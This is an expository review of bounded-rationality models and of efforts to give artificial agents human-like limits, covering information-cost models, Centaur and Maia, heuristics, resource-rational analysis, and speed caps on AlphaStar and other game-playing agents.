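*Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Lindig-León, Gottwald and Braun, 2019) shows how a limit in bits can change the kind of answer an agent gives. A hypothetical game uses photographs of 12 animals, two from each of six categories such as dogs or snakes. The player earns $1 for naming the exact breed or species, $0.80 for the category and $0.60 for a broad group such as mammals. Naming the exact animal takes about 3.6 bits. A player with only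 2.6 bits can identify the category and earn $0.80, or guess between the two animals in it and earn $0.50 on average. With 1.6 bits, the broad group is the best answer.

They tested a version of this game with 11 people, including the lead author. Participants judged how round an ellipse was and could answer on a scale with 12, six or three intervals, worth 1, 0.8 or 0.6 points respectively. The researchers made the ellipses harder to see in some conditions and cut the time for answering from 5 seconds to 0.45 seconds in others. Participants changed how precisely they answered as their resources changed, in line with the theory. An agent that must always answer with the same precision couldn't reproduce this, whatever value of β its designer chose.

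Attention can also be penalized in agents that learn. In *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022) trained a simulated manager to set wages, with a penalty for each bit of information it took in about its employees. Each source of information can have its own penalty, just as a used car's price is easier to learn than its condition. Wage gaps based on ability closed when the manager took in little information about output, whereas employees worked harder for almost no extra pay when it took in little about effort. A single limit on total attention would have hidden this difference. In the earlier experiment with symbol panels, people in a hurry dropped one clue and kept another, which gives some support for treating sources separately, but Mu and colleagues had no human data for their wage problem.

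### When the other players make mistakes too

In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do, and they make mistakes too. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) builds these mistakes into the definition of equilibrium. Each player gives a quantal response, choosing better actions more often but not always, and errors are more likely when they reduce the player's payoff less. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player also has correct beliefs about how often the others choose each action, errors included.

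In the most common version, the choice probabilities follow the KL formula with a uniform default. The rationality parameter goes by the name λ, and each action's utility is its expected payoff given what the others do. (This λ is therefore the reverse of Matějka and McKay's, where a high λ means costly information and more mistakes.)

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain the idea with a congestion game, adapted here to two drivers. Each chooses between a tunnel, which is always worth 0.5, and a bridge, which is worth 1.2 minus the probability that the other driver takes it. With λ = 5, a driver who expects the other to take the bridge half the time finds it worth 0.2 more than the tunnel and takes it 73% of the time. But if the other driver does the same, the bridge is worth slightly less than the tunnel, so 73% is too high. If both drivers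 behave alike, their beliefs match their behaviour only when each takes the bridge 61% of the time.

With λ = 1 the equilibrium is 54%, close to a coin toss. With λ = 50 it is 68%. Without any errors it is 70%, which is the Nash equilibrium, where neither driver can gain by changing her choice. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that their equilibria approach Nash equilibria as errors disappear.

Players who follow level-k reasoning are usually wrong about each other, because each thinks the others stop a step earlier. In a quantal response equilibrium, the players' only flaw is that they choose imprecisely, and each knows how imprecise the others are. That is a lot to expect of people with limited reasoning. A designer who gives an agent a human value of λ, the model's precision parameter, limits only the precision of the agent's choices.

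Goeree and colleagues also respond to the criticism that the theory can fit any behaviour. The criticism is correct if the errors can follow any pattern, but researchers normally assume that the errors for each action are independent and come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a player with two actions can't choose the worse one more than half the time.

### A learning agent that pays for complexity

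The models above assume that the agent knows what its actions are worth. In reinforcement learning, a program has to discover this by trial and error from the rewards it receives. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, added an information cost to a standard learning method called SARSA, and named the result MI-SARSA. (This Sims is the cognitive scientist Chris R. Sims, not the economist.)

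The agent keeps a table of values, Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. It also keeps a default policy, a running average of how often it has taken each action across all situations. At each step it does the following.

1. It takes an action, with higher-valued actions more likely, and receives a reward *r*.
2. It moves the default policy slightly towards that action.
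3. It computes a penalised reward, r − w · (log π(a|s) − log p(a)). Here π(a|s) is the probability of the action in this situation, p(a) is its default probability, and *w* is the penalty weight.
4. It picks its next action and moves the old value Q(s, a) part of the way towards the penalised reward plus the discounted value of the next situation and action.

Suppose the agent goes right 90% of the time in one square of a grid, but only 30% of the time overall. The natural logarithms of these two probabilities differ by 1.1, so with a penalty weight of 2 the agent loses 2.2 points for going right there. An action that is rarer in this square than overall earns a bonus, but the average penalty is never negative. Because the value of each action includes later penalties, the agent learns to avoid routes that will require unusual moves later.

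Wu and Sims use β for the penalty weight, written here as w. A larger weight means less processing, whereas a larger rationality parameter means more. The two aren't exact inverses, because MI-SARSA turns values into choices with a separate temperature, τ, which adds randomness. In a one-step problem with a fixed default, learning can settle only where the rationality parameter is 1/(w + τ). The default enters the choice probabilities raised to the power w/(w + τ), so it influences choices less than in the KL formula unless the temperature is small. A designer who had estimated the rationality parameter from people would have to convert it to a penalty weight before using it in MI-SARSA.

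Wu and Sims tested the agent in two small grid worlds. In an 8 × 8 version of Frozen Lake, it gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for falling into a hole. In Cliff Walking, a 4 × 12 grid, it lost 100 points for stepping off a cliff. In both, it lost a point for each step. Wu and Sims varied the penalty weight from 0 to 5 and trained 50 agents at each setting for 1,000 rounds.

In both worlds, average reward rose with policy complexity, the average log-ratio from step 3. Agents whose actions depended more on their position earned more reward. This mostly confirms that the penalty does what Wu and Sims designed it to do, since an agent penalized for distinguishing between squares will distinguish less and walk into more holes.

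The model's reaction-time predictions could be more informative. Wu and Sims assume that the reaction time in a situation is a constant plus a multiple of the KL divergence between the policy there and the default policy, which extends Hick's law to sequential decisions. With a larger penalty weight, the predicted times fell almost to the minimum in most squares, but they stayed longer near the goal, beside the holes and on the narrow path above the cliff, where mistakes have worse consequences.

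Wu and Sims calculate the times for these squares afterwards, rather than making the program pause. They set the constant to 0.001 and the multiple to 1 arbitrarily and didn't fit the model to human data, so it predicts where people should hesitate but not for how many seconds. It also equates slow decisions with unusual ones. A chess player may need ten minutes to find out that her usual reply is correct, but the model would predict almost no time for that decision.

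In a final experiment, the agents went through 20 variants of each world in a row, for 100 rounds each. Wu and Sims compared the average reward in the first 20 rounds of each new variant with that in the last 20 rounds of the previous one. Agents with a small penalty weight lost the most reward at each switch, because they had learned the details of a particular map. As the weight increased, the drop shrank towards zero, but the reward at the end of each variant also fell steadily.

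A smaller drop in performance after a switch doesn't show that human-like limits make an agent more robust, or that the limited agent performed better in the new world than the unlimited one. Each agent's drop is measured relative to its own earlier performance, and an agent that was already doing badly can't fall much further. At the largest weights, performance sometimes rose after a switch, which Wu and Sims attribute partly to the agents still learning.

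## Should the agent copy human choices, human shortcuts or human resources?

An engineer can train an agent on records of what people chose, program it with the rules of thumb that people seem to use, or penalize its processing so that it has something like a person's resources and must work out how best to use them. All three methods can start from the same experiment and produce similar behavior there, but the resulting agents behave differently when the situation changes.

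Suppose the housing office builds three simulated renters from its records of people searching for seven days. The first copies choices, so it accepts flats scoring above 75, as most people in the records did. The second copies a shortcut, viewing two flats and then taking the next one that beats both. The third copies a limit on planning. It can plan only two days ahead, so each day it sets its threshold as if it had to take whatever it sees two days later. All three take Sunday's flat if they have taken nothing earlier. The office then moves them to the city where scores run only from 0 to 60.

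| What the program copies | Average score, first city | Average score, second city |
|---|---|---|
| Choices (yes above 75) | 81 | 30 |
| A shortcut (beat the first two) | 69 | 41 |
| Resources (plan two days ahead) | 79 | 48 |

The copied threshold does best in the first city and worst in the second. The shortcut compares flats only with each other, so it works on any scale. The planner does well in both cities if someone gives it the range of scores in the second.

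The aim, though, is to imitate real renters, not to get a high score. If renters in the second city also held out for 75 until Sunday, the program that copied choices would be the best stand-in for them. The office therefore needs to know how well each method reproduces human behavior on familiar and new tasks, whether anyone can tell why the program made its choices, and which human errors it makes.

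### Learning from chess players' moves

An engineer can copy human choices by training a model to give a high probability to whatever the person did next. This method is attractive because it requires no theory of how people decide, only many recorded decisions, which online chess supplies. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used games from the website Lichess to train Maia, a set of nine neural networks. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in a different narrow range of ratings, and the ranges ran from 1100 (fairly weak) to 1900 (strong).

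They first tested the usual way of weakening a chess program, which is to cap how many moves ahead it searches. They capped Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at 15 different depths, and these versions chose the same move as human players 33% to 41% of the time. The versions that searched deepest best predicted human moves at almost every skill level, even for weak players they would easily have beaten. A cap on search can therefore make an engine lose as often as a weak player without making it choose the same moves.

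Maia's networks did better, matching 46% to 53% of moves by players rated 1100 to 1900. Each was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small amount of search to Maia, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. People look ahead in chess, so the drop probably means this kind of search differs from theirs.

Maia also predicted people's blunders better than Leela did, an engine that learned by playing against itself. But Maia outputs the most probable move according to its predictions, so it can predict errors without making them. Suppose 40% of weak players find the right move in some position and the other 60% divide equally among six different mistakes. The right move is then the most likely one, and a program that always plays the most likely move never errs in that position, though most people do. To reproduce the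 mistakes, the program has to choose at random according to the predicted probabilities.

Later programs extended the approach. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with a single model for all skill levels, trained on 169 million games. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which also models how long people ponder and when they resign. These programs reproduce more of what players do but don't explain why they do it. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) criticises Maia for not explicitly modelling the thinking behind a move. Maia is also confined to chess, so an engineer who wanted a human-like opponent in another game would have to start again with records of that game.

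### One model for 160 experiments

Centaur is an attempt to copy human choices across many tasks with a single model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues started from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments that they had rewritten as text, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, 0.15% as many, to predict only the participants' responses, not the surrounding instructions.

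Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment and tested how well Centaur predicted their choices. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what people chose. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and cognitive models designed for the individual experiments 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave the human choice a probability of roughly 64%, against 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared.

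The tests of transfer matter more for an engineer who wants an agent to act like a person in a new setting. In one experiment in Psych-101, participants travel by spaceship in search of treasure. Centaur also predicted people's choices well in a version with magic carpets that it hadn't been trained on, where it scored 0.51 and the cognitive model 0.61. In another test, people chose among three options in a task that Centaur had seen only with two. Centaur scored 0.42 and the cognitive model 0.98. Guessing among three options would score 1.10, so the cognitive model had learned almost nothing useful for this task. Binz and colleagues had fitted it to the two-option version and didn't refit it, so the comparison is a fair test of transfer but doesn't show how well a model designed for the new task would do. Centaur also beat Llama on logical reasoning, a subject they had deliberately kept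 out of the training data.

The cognitive models were also at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues gave each model one set of parameter values for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit these models to one person at a time. Centaur's input included everything a participant had done so far in the session, so it could adjust its predictions to that person.

### Predicting a person and behaving like one

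A model can predict people well and still behave unlike them when it acts alone. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a game in which a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through they swap. A model that predicts "same as last time" will be right on most trials, because people mostly repeat their last choice. When it plays alone, it will tend to stay with the machine it started on, even after the swap.

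Centaur played this game by itself for 100 trials, with the swap after 50. It adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never left the machine that had stopped paying. Llama without the extra training adapted more clearly, although it had been the worse predictor. The comparison data came from a simple learning model, not from people, so this test is better evidence of a gap between prediction and behaviour than of how far Centaur is from humans.

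Namazova and colleagues used human data for the horizon task, in which players choose between two options either once or six times. People with six choices explore more at first because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that it showed neither the human effect of a longer horizon nor the human improvement over the six choices. The two teams measured different things, and players can earn similar totals even if they make their choices in a different order. In a simulation, that order is often what matters. Centaur also made far more errors than people when the rule changed in a card-sorting test outside its training data.

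Other critics asked what Centaur's predictions rest on. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted the participants' choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. When the test deleted everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still beat those models on two tasks. The article concludes that Centaur relies on statistical cues instead of understanding the task. However, Centaur did best with the intact text, so it made some use of the instructions. The false order is also weak evidence, because the record that followed it showed that the participant didn't always press J, and a good predictor should rely on the record. An earlier test, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed only the crucial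 parts of the instructions and found a similar result.

Tests of memory and speed are the most damaging for an engineer who wants human limits. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics had found Centaur's digit recall excessive and its reaction times superhuman, and a reprint of the story, Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, gives the figures. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people commonly manage about seven, and could be prompted to respond in one millisecond. The speed result may be weak evidence, since a language model can write down any reaction time it is asked for. Binz and colleagues had used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to predict people's real response times, and it predicted them better than the other models did. The memory result is harder to dismiss,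 because training on millions of choices by people with limited memories taught the model to predict those people but left it able to repeat a long string. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues more generally that the most basic constraints of human cognition don't limit the model.

Critics also doubt that a model explains the mind just because it predicts behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms and would probably predict any data with enough regularity, human or not. On the second point, Binz and colleagues had reported that in a study of economic games, Centaur predicted human responses with 64% accuracy but those of an artificial agent with only 35%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) says that researchers have to understand how Psych-101 was built before they can tell cognitive modelling from the effects of learning one particular dataset.

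Binz and colleagues have given critics only a partial reply. In their paper, they call Centaur a computational model and describe turning it into a theory of cognition as the next step, so they don't yet claim that it explains the mind. Binz has also defended it as a way to try out experiments before running them on people, but that use depends on how the model behaves on its own, which is where Namazova and colleagues found it weakest. Live Science asked the team about one of the critical studies for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no answer by publication.

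Language models without any such training sometimes make errors that look human. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) surveys studies in which models preferred stereotyped stories, as people do, or failed to update their beliefs on simple evidence. Most of these studies tested GPT-4 and other models from that period, which are far weaker than current models. An error that a model makes because it is weak may disappear in the next version, so a designer can't rely on it as a human limit.

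### Programming the shortcut itself

A designer who copies human shortcuts gives the agent the rules that people seem to follow. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have studied many such rules, which they call fast and frugal heuristics. In one of them, take-the-best, a person compares two options on one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable. As soon as a cue favours one option, she chooses that option and ignores the remaining cues.

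Suppose four experts have each given two products a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the buyer knows which expert is right most often. That expert likes only product A, and the other three like only product B. Take-the-best chooses A after looking only at the best expert's ratings. Counting the votes would favour B by three to one. A weighted sum would also favour B, by 2.1 to 0.9, if the experts' weights were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, from best to worst.

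Ignoring three experts saves time, and Gigerenzer and colleagues claim that in suitable environments it can also improve accuracy. A complex rule has to estimate its weights from past cases, and with few cases the estimates partly reflect chance. Suppose a shortcut's crude weights add 4 points of squared error to its predictions, however much experience the buyer has, while estimated weights add 60/*n* points after *n* past cases. After 10 cases, the complex rule adds 6 points, so the shortcut is more accurate. The complex rule is more accurate only beyond 15 cases. Shortcuts also do well when one cue matters more than all the later ones together, because the later cues can't change the answer.

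As with Simon's scissors, whether a rule is good depends on the environment. A programmed shortcut therefore transfers only to environments of the right kind, and somebody has to decide which rule fits where. But anyone can read the rule and see in advance where it will go wrong. An agent that uses take-the-best will err whenever several lesser cues outweigh the best one, and it will err in the same way every time, whereas people are less consistent.

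It can be hard to establish that people use a given shortcut at all. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to study choices between two products, each with four expert ratings. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to explain the participants' choices. One of its suggestions was that people count the positive ratings and turn to the best expert only to break a tie. This rule fitted the choices better than take-the-best, vote counting or the weighted sum, but much worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better).

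Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the new rule had missed, in which people had followed a better expert against the majority. A rule that blends vote counting with take-the-best, instead of switching between them, scored 71.7. A readable rule of a few lines therefore matched the 70-billion-parameter model that had helped researchers find it. The evidence for the blend is weaker. The full dataset had fewer than 100 participants and the analysis focused on the tenth held back for testing, so the result probably rests on ten people at most. The researchers also seem to have used the same people to improve the rule and to score it.

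### Giving the agent a human budget

Copying resources leaves the choice of rule to optimisation. Its starting point in computer science is bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed in the 1990s. The classical theory asks for the best action in each situation. Russell and Subramanian instead ask for the best program that a given machine can run. If L_M is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V(l, M, E) is the average utility that program *l* earns on that machine in environment E, the bounded-optimal program is

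l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M

V already accounts for time spent thinking, because a slow program acts late. The designer does the optimising beforehand, so the agent doesn't have to reason about its own reasoning. This avoids the endless regress that worried Ortega and colleagues.

For a machine that can only store a single number and compare flats with it, the best program in the first city is to accept the first flat above 72, or Sunday's flat if there is none. Satisficing is therefore bounded-optimal for this machine, and the theory also gives the aspiration level, which Simon had left to experience. In the second city the best level is 43. To find the best level, the designer needs the knowledge of the environment that Simon's house seller lacked.

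Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths turned this idea into a five-step method for studying people. Resource-rational analysis, which they set out in 2020, explains behaviour as the best use of limited cognitive resources.

1. Describe the problem that the person is solving and what a perfect solution would be.
2. Propose which procedures the mind could use to approximate that solution, and what each costs.
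3. Work out which procedure gives the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions about the problem, the procedures or the costs where the predictions fail, and repeat.

Lieder and Griffiths' account of anchoring shows how this works. Anchoring is the tendency for estimates to stay too close to a number the person has just considered. Suppose a woman must estimate the monthly rent of a flat. With unlimited thought she would arrive at $1,200, but she has just seen $2,000 in an advertisement. In their account, she starts from $2,000 and makes a series of small random adjustments, which on average bring her closer to $1,200. Each adjustment takes time and tends to help less than the one before.

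For simplicity, suppose each adjustment halves the remaining gap, which starts at $800. The first removes $400 of error, the next $200, then $100, then $50. If an adjustment is worth the effort to her only when it removes more than $60 of error, she should stop after three and say $1,300. Had the advertisement said $400, she would have stopped at $1,100. The two answers differ by $200, although in both cases she knows the same things and uses her time as well as possible.

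An agent built on this account would inherit anchoring, and the error would shrink when accuracy mattered more, as it plausibly does in people. But the agent would inherit the error only if it used the same procedure. A program with the same budget that looked up the average rent would show no anchoring. A human budget limits an agent, but it needn't produce human errors if the agent's procedures aren't human, as with the capped versions of Stockfish.

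### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

Critics object that a modeller who is free to choose the cost can make almost anything look optimal. If the woman doesn't adjust at all and says $2,000, the modeller can say that each adjustment would have cost her more than $400. If she says $1,600, the modeller can put the cost between $200 and $400. The modeller can find a cost that makes any given number of adjustments optimal, so a good fit to a single answer is no evidence that she used her resources well.

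Bowers and Davis (2012) raised a related objection to Bayesian models, which explain behaviour as near-optimal use of uncertain evidence. Their opponents said such models explain what a behaviour is for. Bowers and Davis replied that, in practice, researchers also took a model's success as evidence that people are close to optimal. Their argument wasn't about models that penalise processing, but adding a penalty gives the modeller one more thing to adjust.

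Defenders of resource-rational analysis reply that one experiment can refute a model built with the approach, even though the approach itself isn't meant to be refuted that way. The modeller has to fix the cost in one condition and use it to predict behaviour in another. If the woman stopped at $1,300, her cost per adjustment was between $50 and $100. If accuracy then becomes twice as important, the fourth adjustment is worth $100 and the fifth $50, so for any cost in that range she should make exactly four and say $1,250. If she still says $1,300, the model is wrong.

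This reply works as long as the modeller keeps the cost fixed. But the last step of the method allows revision, and a modeller who changes the cost after every failure is open to the critics' objection again. Measuring the cost separately, for example by timing how long an adjustment takes, would leave less room for this.

### Working back from behaviour to a budget

Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas proposed a way to estimate a reasoning budget from choices alone. Their latent inference budget model assumes that a person follows a step-by-step planning procedure and stops after an unknown number of steps. The model computes how likely the person's choices would be under each possible budget, and infers the budget and the person's goals together.

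Suppose a player attempts four puzzles that need one, two, three and four moves of planning. She solves the two shorter ones and fails the others. Assume that players solve a puzzle 95% of the time if it is within their budget and 20% of the time by luck if it isn't. Her results have a probability of 58% if her budget is two moves, 12% if it is one, and less than 4% if it is three or four. If all four budgets seemed equally likely beforehand, there is a 78% chance that her budget is two moves.

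A model that treats the player's failures as random errors would capture only that she got half the puzzles wrong. It would give every puzzle the same 50% error rate, so it would assign her results a probability of 6%. The budget model does better because it predicts which puzzles she will fail. A simulated player with her budget would fail on the hard puzzles instead of at random.

Estimates of planning depth depend on the planning procedure they assume. If an engineer used Stockfish as the planner and its search depth as the budget, the best match for even a weak player would probably be one of the deepest versions, because those predicted weak players' moves best. This wouldn't mean that beginners plan 15 moves ahead. Weak players also judge positions badly, and a model that varies only the budget can't represent that.

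### Laboratories, crowds and individuals

Experimenters can change one thing at a time, as Ortega and Stocker did when they varied the length of their trials. A chess website offers far more decisions, made by people who care about the result, but each player decides how long to think, and nobody recorded what they were trying to do.

Large natural datasets also need cleaning, which can remove the evidence an engineer wants. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out the fastest chess games and all moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, to avoid moves made almost at random. This filtering was sensible for predicting ordinary play, but it removed the moments when human limits matter most. Psych-101 has different gaps, since it contains only experiments that can be written as text, mostly with participants from rich Western countries.

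Deciding whom to copy raises a similar difficulty, because a program that copies the combined choices of people with different standards can be inconsistent even if each person is consistent. Suppose half of all renters accept anything above 60 and the other half hold out for 90. A program that copies the combined record will accept a 75 half the time. It may turn down an 80 on Tuesday and take a 65 on Wednesday, which no renter in either group would do.

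A program can avoid this by using a person's earlier choices. Once a renter has turned down an 80, she must belong to the fussier group. Centaur can use a participant's history this way. When Binz and colleagues ran it alone on a task that people approach in distinct ways, its runs showed the same mix of approaches instead of a single compromise. But Psych-101 contains little about participants' age, personality or other traits, so the model has little to distinguish one person from another before the first choice.

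Training a model from scratch to copy one person's choices is rarely practical, since each Maia chess network needed 12 million games, far more than anyone plays. A model of shortcuts or resources may have only two or three adjustable values, and a few hundred choices can be enough to estimate them. But such a model makes stronger assumptions about how the person thinks, and if those assumptions are wrong, more data from that person won't correct them.

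## What happened when game-playing programs were held to human speed?

Video games provide the best-documented trials of human-derived limits on artificial agents. Between 2017 and 2019, several research teams slowed their programs to roughly human speed, or restricted what they could see, and had them play against skilled people. Most of these limits applied to perception and action, such as reaction time and how often a program acted. The researchers didn't try to match human memory or planning depth. Training rewarded the programs for winning, so their play tended to show where the limits had gaps.

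### Slower on average, faster in battle

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight. Both play at the same time, so speed is valuable. Players measure it in actions per minute, where an action is a command such as selecting a group of soldiers or ordering them to attack.

In January 2019, the AI company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). DeepMind had limited how often AlphaStar could act and claimed that it played at about human speed, but many observers disagreed. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) checked the claim against recordings of the games, which list every command.

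| Actions per minute | AlphaStar | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Average, second game against MaNa | 180 | 270 (MaNa) |
| Fastest five seconds of that game | 495 | 615 (MaNa) |
| Five-second peaks in combat, several games | Over 500 on six occasions | Usually 200 to 350 |

MaNa acted fastest early in the game, when little was happening. He was switching between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar was fastest during the battle that probably decided the game, when most of its actions were precisely timed orders to its units.

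The combat figures for professionals come from 15 recordings of matches between them. Outside combat, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute. Korzekwa wasn't confident that any of them had exceeded 450 in combat without repeated clicks or routine orders to buildings. One player won with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in each of its five wins over MaNa.

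Korzekwa is not an expert player, and he judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting. But he looked for exceptionally fast players, which should have made the human figures too high if anything, so the gap in combat speed is probably real.

Matching the human average failed because AlphaStar saved its actions for when they mattered most. Suppose a program may average 180 actions per minute over a ten-minute game, or 1,800 in total. If it takes 150 per minute for nine and a half minutes, it has 375 left for a 30-second battle, a rate of 750 per minute. A person can't do this, because going slower earlier doesn't let her click several times as fast later. Under a cap on the total, the best policy is to use actions where they help most, and AlphaStar learned this by playing to win, without being programmed to do it.

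AlphaStar also saw the whole map at once, except for areas that the rules hid from both players. For a live game in January, DeepMind used a version that had to move a camera around the map as people do, and MaNa won. The game was a poor test of the camera's effect because the new version had only half as much training and MaNa found a tactic that it handled badly.

### A cap on every five seconds

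Later in 2019, DeepMind tested AlphaStar under stricter limits, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The program now viewed the map through a camera and received only basic information about enemy units outside the camera's view. It could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. About 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action. AlphaStar also chose in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be late to notice unexpected events.

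A limit of 22 actions in five seconds is 264 per minute by the program's own count. A footnote in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post announcing the results, explains that one of the program's actions combines a selection, an order and a target. The game counts this as up to three actions, so the limit could be as high as 792 per minute by the measure used for people. However, camera movements counted toward the program's limit, although the game doesn't count them as actions. An engineer who used a human count as the program's limit could be wrong by a factor of three.

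The new cap mostly prevented the saving up of actions seen in January, because an unused action was lost after five seconds. It still allowed some bursts. The game advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, so under the published rule a program could in principle use all 22 actions within one second and none in the next four.

Korzekwa looked at recordings of online games that players believed they had played against this newer AlphaStar, and saw no peak above 380 actions per minute. Vinyals and colleagues report higher peaks for the final version, from 621 to 1,192 depending on which of the game's three races it played. The corresponding human peaks ranged from 890 to 4,199. People can reach thousands of actions per minute by holding down a key that repeats a command, so AlphaStar's lower peaks are weak evidence that it played at human speed.

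Wünsch, one of the professionals who had lost to the earlier version, approved the new limits. He found the program's control precise but theoretically within human ability, and noticed that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places. An expert can notice things that no single count measures. But Wünsch had advised DeepMind and co-authored the paper, so he wasn't an independent judge.

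Under these limits, AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked players on the game's European server and reached the top league with all three races. It played anonymously, but some opponents worked out afterwards that they had played it. According to Korzekwa, it never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts strong players use to select units. It also made mistakes that strong players almost never make, such as trapping its own units behind its buildings. Limiting its speed hadn't made it err like a human, just as limiting Stockfish's search hadn't made it choose the moves a human would.

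### Tighter and looser caps

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents with caps ranging from zero actions to twice the chosen limit, and with no cap. Tighter caps made the agents much weaker but, surprisingly, looser caps weakened them too. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents with more actions may have spent their training refining combat instead of learning varied strategies.

This result suggests that a cap can influence which strategies an agent learns. But the experiment used only one map, one race and much less training, and the opponents were other programs. With longer training, the faster agents might have learned both skills. Extra speed may also still help against people, since the less restricted January version of AlphaStar had beaten two professionals.

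In another test, the chosen cap didn't affect how well a version of AlphaStar that had only learned to imitate people played, presumably because a program that copies human play rarely needs more actions than people take. A cap that seems harmless at this stage may affect its play once the program is learning to win.

AlphaStar also had a limit on its policy that resembles the KL cost. It first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Then, as it learned to win, it received a penalty whenever its action probabilities departed from those of the imitating version, which therefore served as its default policy. The penalty was meant to keep the program exploring a variety of human strategies, not to make the contest fair. Vinyals and colleagues found this use of human data critical to good performance.

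The penalty for departing from human behaviour may have made the contest fairer anyway. AlphaStar could select any set of units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than people can. Vinyals and colleagues say that it didn't seem to exploit this ability, which they attribute to the influence of human play. Their evidence is mainly Wünsch's impression, but such a penalty could plausibly restrain abilities that nobody thought to cap.

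### Reaction time and aim

In capture the flag, two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it home. Tagging an opponent with a gun-like gadget sends that opponent back to base. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents for a version of this game and tested them with 40 experienced players of such games. A team of two agents captured 16 more flags per game, on average, than a team of two humans.

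The agents saw a coarse image of 84 by 84 pixels and had simpler controls than humans did. This probably handicapped them at long range, where they made 0.5% of their tags, compared with 17% for humans. At short range they were faster and more accurate. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans. These times include aiming and deciding, so they are longer than reaction time alone. The agents hit 80% of the time, compared with 48% for humans.

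Jaderberg and colleagues then tested how much these advantages mattered by impairing the trained agents in games against scripted opponents. With roughly human accuracy, the agents won less often than before but still more often than people. Their average lead in flags was no longer clearly larger than people's. Slowing their successful tags to an average of 375 milliseconds did not change how often they won. At 448 milliseconds, their win rate fell to 85%.

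People took 627 milliseconds on average for a successful tag, so the slowest agents were still much faster. The test shows that the agents could do without some of their speed, but not how they would have performed at human speed.

Two professional game testers learned to beat the agents consistently on a single map. They practised on it for six hours, drew the routes that the agents preferred and coordinated their attacks to avoid those routes. When every game had a new map, they won only 25% of games.

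### Training with a delay

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a fighting game in which fractions of a second decide whether an attack lands. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, trained an agent that reacted within 33 milliseconds, while people need more than 200. Against ten highly ranked players, it scored 65 knockouts and suffered 36. But one player found that when he crouched at the edge of the stage, the agent didn't attack and eventually fell off the other side. When the researchers trained agents with delayed reactions, performance fell sharply once the delay reached around 6 to 10 frames.

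Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, investigated why. They held each of the agent's actions in a queue for a fixed time before it took effect. By then the opponent might have jumped or begun an attack, changing the right response. To help, they gave the agent a model that predicted the next moment of the game from the current one and the oldest action in the queue. The agent applied the model repeatedly to predict the situation when its new action would take effect, then chose an action for that situation. People seem to do something similar when they catch a ball.

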